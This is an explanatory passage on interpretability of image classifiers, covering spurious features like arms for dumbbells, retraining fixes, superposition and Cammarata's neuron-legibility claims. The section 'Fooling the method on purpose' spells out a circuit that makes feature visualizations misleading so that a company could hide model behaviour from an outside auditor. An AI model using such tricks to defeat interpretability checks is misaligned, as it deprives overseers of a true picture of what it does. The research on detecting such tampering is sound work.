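Dumbbells are one case of a general problem, in which classifiers learn visual features that are merely likely to appear with an object. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call these features "spurious" and call features that are always part of the object "core". Their examples of spurious features include fingers for the class "Band Aid", which closely resembles the case of arms for dumbbells.

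Singla and Feizi looked for such features in a ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, that had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. This training also makes neurons easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's score. Five online workers saw the photographs that activated each neuron most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether it responded to the object or to something else. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. These proportions don't apply to ImageNet as a whole, because they had selected classes with unusually high or low accuracy.

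They then added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell. Without noise, it recognized 95.4 percent of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise over a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes are an extreme case, but across four standard networks, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much on average as noise on core regions.

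In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) applied a stricter test by checking whether the companion alone is enough to make a classifier predict the class. Their method was related to the one behind the dumbbell pictures. For each of the 1,000 classes, they identified the main ways its training photographs differ. They then started from a plain grey image and used gradient ascent to exaggerate one of these differences. For hummingbirds, one picture showed a bird feeder and no bird. Two people checked the candidates and agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

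Unlike the 2015 post, this study tested the pictures against real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million images for photographs that showed the companion without the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Sometimes the companion outweighed an object from another ImageNet class, as when a photograph of bees on a feeder was labelled as a hummingbird.

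The hummingbird result also weakens the 2015 guess about dumbbells. Only 15 percent of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15 percent show part of one. A network can therefore learn to associate an object with a class even when most training photographs of that class don't show the object, and ImageNet may well contain plenty of photographs of dumbbells without arms.

Neuhaus and colleagues assembled a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, including dumbbells. The dumbbell photographs contain something that often appears with dumbbells but no dumbbells, and at least two of four networks labeled each one "dumbbell". The study's text does not name this companion, so the result alone does not confirm that the networks relied on arms.

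Because the test set consists of known failures, it can't show how often these errors occur in ordinary use. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) provides a partial estimate, attributing up to 15 percent of leading models' errors on man-made objects to spurious correlations. This is probably an undercount, because the method only detects co-occurring objects that are ImageNet classes themselves. It can detect that a ski mask led a network to predict "ski", but not that an arm led it to predict "dumbbell".

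### Do new data or retraining help?

Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that visualization could help correct "training mishaps" like the dumbbell, but did not report retraining the network on images of dumbbells without arms. Later work on other classes gives some idea of how such retraining might work out.

More detailed labels help. The full ImageNet has about 21,000 categories, including some of the companions, such as flags and bird feeders, so a network trained on it has a reason to separate a flag from a flagpole. Neuhaus and colleagues scored networks by the probability that a real photograph of a class gets a higher class score than a photograph of the companion alone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. These are averages over the 100 classes:

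| Network | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on 21,000, then on 1,000 | Trained on 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

Each network improved considerably with the larger set of labels, then lost part of the gain when it went back to 1,000 classes. Models trained on other huge image collections, including billions of captioned pictures from the web, did no better.

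A network can score high and still mislabel many photographs, because the score only compares the two kinds of photograph. The ConvNeXt-L in the middle column scored 0.93 for quills, but it labelled more than 70 percent of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". For hockey pucks, it labelled every photograph without a puck as "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues think the network learned only the players and the rink, and never the puck itself, because pucks are so small in the training photographs.

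They also tried a repair that needs no retraining. Their method, SpuFix, splits a class score into contributions and removes the positive part of any contribution that people have marked as spurious:

new score = old score − Σ max(α_l, 0)

Here α_l is the contribution of spurious feature l. For the ResNet-50 that resists misleading changes to images, the average score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. In a separate check on 30 new photographs of feeders, canal buildings and American flags, wrong answers fell from 21 to 7. Stronger networks gained less. The score of the ConvNeXt-L trained on 1,000 classes rose from 0.803 to 0.819, with no loss of accuracy.

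Retraining can be limited to the final layer, which combines the detected features into class scores. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that this made an ImageNet ResNet-50 rely less on backgrounds, with little loss of accuracy on the original photographs. The earlier layers must therefore have already detected the objects well enough for the final layer to classify them with less help from the background. If dumbbells are similar, the network in the 2015 post may have had good detectors for the dumbbell itself but relied too heavily on the arm.

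## How far can the pictures be trusted?

The dumbbell pictures held up fairly well when Kim and colleagues later used real photographs to test the link between arms and dumbbells. Few optimized images get such a check, so it matters how much a picture can establish without one.

*Feature Visualization* argues for optimizing an image rather than only looking through photographs. Suppose the photographs that most activate a channel all show sailing boats. The channel could be detecting the sail, the mast or the water, and if the three always appear together, you can't tell which from the photographs. Optimization starts from an image with none of them, and gradient ascent adds a pattern only if it raises the activation. A picture full of sails with no water would suggest that the channel responds to sails and that water just tends to appear with them. Likewise, the arms in the dumbbell pictures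 suggest that arms raise the network's score for dumbbells.

Optimization also allows experiments that a fixed collection of photographs does not. A researcher can look for a change to an image that would also activate a second neuron, or repeat the optimization at several points during training to see how a feature forms.

Photographs show what activates a channel moderately as well as what activates it most, whereas gradient ascent usually produces one extreme example. Ascent also involves a trade-off in how tightly to constrain the image. Weak constraints keep out misleading correlations but may produce a picture unlike any the network processes in use, while strong constraints make the picture realistic but can bring the correlations back. The causal argument is therefore strongest for the pictures that least resemble photographs, which are also the easiest to criticize.

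### Fooling the method on purpose

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could change a network's visualizations without changing how it handles photographs. They used the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit gives the score for one class, so they knew what each picture ought to show. In their example, a "fooling circuit" disguises the feather unit, F, as the donut unit, D:

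1. Train a separate classifier, E, to look at the input image and output 1 for a photograph or 0 for a synthetic image.
2. Add a unit B that copies D, but falls to zero when E is 1.
3. Add a unit C that copies F, but falls to zero when E is 0.
4. Add B and C together to make a new output, A, which replaces F.

With k as a very large number, and ReLU as the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the circuit amounts to:

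B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so the network recognizes feathers as before. During gradient ascent, C is zero and the gradient flows only through D, so an experimenter trying to produce a picture of feathers gets a picture of a donut. Step 1 is easy because the ascent starts from noise and the image never looks like a photograph.

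Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the layer, so that each class produced the picture belonging to the class 100 places away. In another version, the units produced the Mona Lisa. Changing all the last-layer visualizations reduced top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is correct, only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. The loss came from the added classifier, which classified 99.49 percent of test images correctly.

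A second trick needs no classifier, because optimized images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. In a middle layer of a ResNet-50, the researchers added filters that stay at zero for natural images and activate only at those higher levels, where they dominate the visualization. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

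Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be a realistic threat. Their example is a company that wants to hide part of a model's behaviour from an outside auditor. Nobody had a reason to do this to the GoogLeNet of 2015. But the circuit shows that a network's visualizations can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, so it is worth checking ordinary networks for a milder version of the problem.

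### Do pictures and photographs activate the same detectors?

For that check, Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a class visualization of a cat captures what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same detectors along the way as a photograph of a cat. They compared activations layer by layer with a rank correlation, r, which is high when two images put a layer's activations in a similar order. They then rescaled the result:

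score = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_picture compares a visualization with photographs of its class, r_same compares photographs of one class with each other, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

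Through the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizzas or airplanes as to cat visualizations. The scores rose in the last third, where some agreement is expected because the ascent directly raises the class score at the end of the network.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization could reasonably differ from photographs in its colours and fine textures. The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to justify, because those layers detect parts of objects, and a cat's eye in a visualization ought to activate the same detectors as an eye in a photograph. Still, a line drawing of a cat might also fail this test, even though it is a good picture of a cat. The result is stronger evidence against using visualizations to explain how the network processes a photograph than against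 using them to find out roughly what a class unit responds to.

The paper also contains a theorem about what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose an experimenter knows exactly which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and both activations, f_max and f_min. The experimenter then has to predict the activation f(x) for a new image x. Always guessing the midpoint limits the error without using the pictures at all:

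|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from its two extreme images can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's range. For any unit, there could be another with the same two extreme images and the same activations for them, but with such different activations for other images that the prediction is wrong by at least that much. Extra knowledge about the unit helps only if it is very restrictive, for example that the activation changes slowly as the image changes. Then it is at least possible to tell from the two pictures whether the activation for another image is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

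This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that units in trained networks usually behave this way. A careful researcher also looks at photographs that activate the unit. Several experiments have tested how much people learn from the pictures, including two from 2021 led by Judy Borowski and Roland Zimmermann. Geirhos and colleagues cite these experiments and conclude that the pictures seem to provide some information but that people often struggle to make sense of them.

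They still consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network, but they advise confirming the resulting ideas some other way, as Kim and colleagues did with the dumbbells.

### One neuron for cats and cars

Even an accurate picture is hard to interpret if the neuron behind it responds to more than one kind of thing. The standard example is channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer 4e, or 4e:55. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed that images optimized to activate this channel included cats, foxes and cars. The paper suggested that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

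Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons. A layer with d channels has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if the layer represents more than d features, they have to share channels, so individual channels respond to several features. This causes little confusion if the features rarely occur together, as with cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) accepts that single neurons can encode unrelated features and tries to separate them by finding the circuit responsible for each.

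In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. He had helped establish the view he now rejects when he and Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 detects V shapes. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 高 (2026) reports that pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Cammarata's team looked at the images that most activate the neuron and those that most suppress it. They also tuned the constraints on the ascent so that the generated image followed the activations real photographs produce, which addresses the kind of mismatch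 that Geirhos and colleagues had measured. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) adds that Cammarata examined the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons.

The flames and water jets are the best evidence for this reading, because neither belongs in a mixture of cats and cars. But "V shape" is a loose description, and someone looking for Vs can find them in many photographs. A stricter test would change only the shape, for instance by comparing pointed and rounded drawings of the same cat. Cammarata's team has run a similar test with text. According to DeepTech深科技, AI agents used written explanations of 200 randomly chosen neurons to compose new examples. Where the team could assess an explanation, 76 percent of the examples meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, as did 11 percent of similar examples meant not to activate it.

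### Why the ascent drifts toward dogs

Cammarata and Olah found a circuit that seemed to show a car feature spreading into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they were not dog neurons. As 高 explains his account, GoogLeNet has so many dog-related neurons that once the ascent produces something slightly doglike, it gets stuck in a "dog basin". The optimized images of these neurons therefore all showed dogs, whatever had first activated them.

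The team traced the circuit and switched off parts of it to see what changed. They concluded that the neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera, as the front of a car can be. The car signal then passes to later neurons that help classify cars.

If this is right, a dog's face in a cloud could start with a detector for symmetrical, front-facing things rather than a dog detector, and the many dog detectors could then add the fur and the snout. The training data would still be the underlying cause, but we would overestimate how much of the layer is devoted to dogs if we judged by how many appear in DeepDream's pictures.

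### Was the network tangled, or were the tools weak?

Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer of detectors, whose pictures in the 2017 appendix were mostly "nonsensical collages." Cammarata says the network's architecture overloaded the later layers and weak visualization tools made them look even worse.

To test this, Cammarata trained a network with more recent architectural improvements on the same data, without making it larger. DeepTech深科技 identifies the design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. Between 99 and 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easily interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions did not combine unrelated things. One neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons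 for specific cars.

高 cut layer 3b of GoogLeNet from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Under superposition, the remaining neurons would be expected to respond to unrelated features. Instead, 高 reports that one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and that two others covered round shapes.

These experiments are good evidence that crowding can broaden a network's detectors. The 3b experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because that early layer mostly detects curves and textures and has few unrelated things to mix. The ConvNeXt result is stronger, but DeepDream used a different network. Cammarata says that the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He argues that even there, the least legible neurons start by detecting one subject and then come to detect related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization.

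The curve detectors that Gorton found spread across several channels are awkward for Cammarata's view, because studying neurons one at a time would miss them. Cammarata distrusts the sparse autoencoder she used. According to 高, he found that its features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and he suspects that some are artifacts of the tool. But *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

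The case for superposition is also incomplete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with spare capacity, and that researchers have not measured how much of the mixing in a trained network comes from superposition. So even if the V-shape explanation were wrong, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would not prove superposition.

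Much of the criticism of Cammarata's essay has been about language models or the field as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is also about language models, so it adds little to the argument about GoogLeNet.

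### What carries over to DeepDream

Most of these objections concern images generated from noise to activate one neuron or class. DeepDream starts with a photograph and amplifies the activity of a whole layer, which makes some of the objections weaker and others stronger.

The fooling circuit would not work well on DeepDream at first, because its classifier would label the starting photograph as natural and leave the normal path open, at least until the image had changed enough to look synthetic. The filters that switch on at high activations could be more effective, because DeepDream deliberately raises activations. Neither method affects DeepDream images from a network that nobody has tampered with.

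The mismatch between visualizations and photographs varies in degree. DeepDream's first step uses the activations and gradient of a real photograph, so it accurately shows which small changes would strengthen the layer's response to that photograph. Each later step starts from a less natural image. A dream made in 40 steps is therefore more likely to reflect how the network handles photographs than the end of a 4,000-step zoom loop. The score devised by Geirhos and colleagues could measure how quickly the mismatch grows.

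The theorem assumes that the experimenter has found the image with the highest possible activation. DeepDream stops long before that, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but stopping early doesn't guarantee that the pictures can be trusted.

The dispute over 4e:55 affects how we interpret DeepDream images more than how they look. A rotation of the channels, like the one Bau and colleagues tried, leaves DeepDream's pictures unchanged, so we can't use them to choose between Cammarata's account and the superposition account. Under either account, the pictures would still drift toward dogs, because DeepDream's feedback strengthens whatever the most active detectors have already added.

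In the interview Bailey published in January 2019, Mordvintsev said that after DeepDream's release he had concentrated on finding out how things worked, but added, "I can't say that after three years of research that I understand it."

### Keeping the images closer to photographs

One recent method replaces the search for a single extreme image with a search for a whole range of plausible ones. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from p(x), the probability of an image x among natural images, and s(x), the activation of the feature under study. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is

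q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the method produces ordinary natural images. Increasing β makes images that activate the feature more common, while p continues to hold back anything that looks like static.

In practice, a diffusion model takes the place of p. It generates a picture by removing noise in stages, and the feature's activation steers it at each stage. This method, EnergyDPS, targets features found by applying a relative of the sparse autoencoder to DINOv3.

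They also compared the formula with a simple cutoff that keeps only images above a certain activation, as a search through a photo collection does. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they matched the average activation of the two methods and measured how far each moved from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest activation tested, the formula moved 0.51 and the cutoff moved 0.62. A cutoff also tends to select examples that only just pass it, so a small change in the threshold can change what the feature appears to mean.

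EnergyDPS would be a risky way to investigate the dumbbells. Suppose the generator produces dumbbells with arms three times as often as dumbbells without them, and the feature responds equally to both. The formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so three quarters of the dumbbells in the finished pictures would still have arms. To find the feature's contribution, a researcher would have to check whether arms are more common in those pictures than in dumbbells generated at β = 0.
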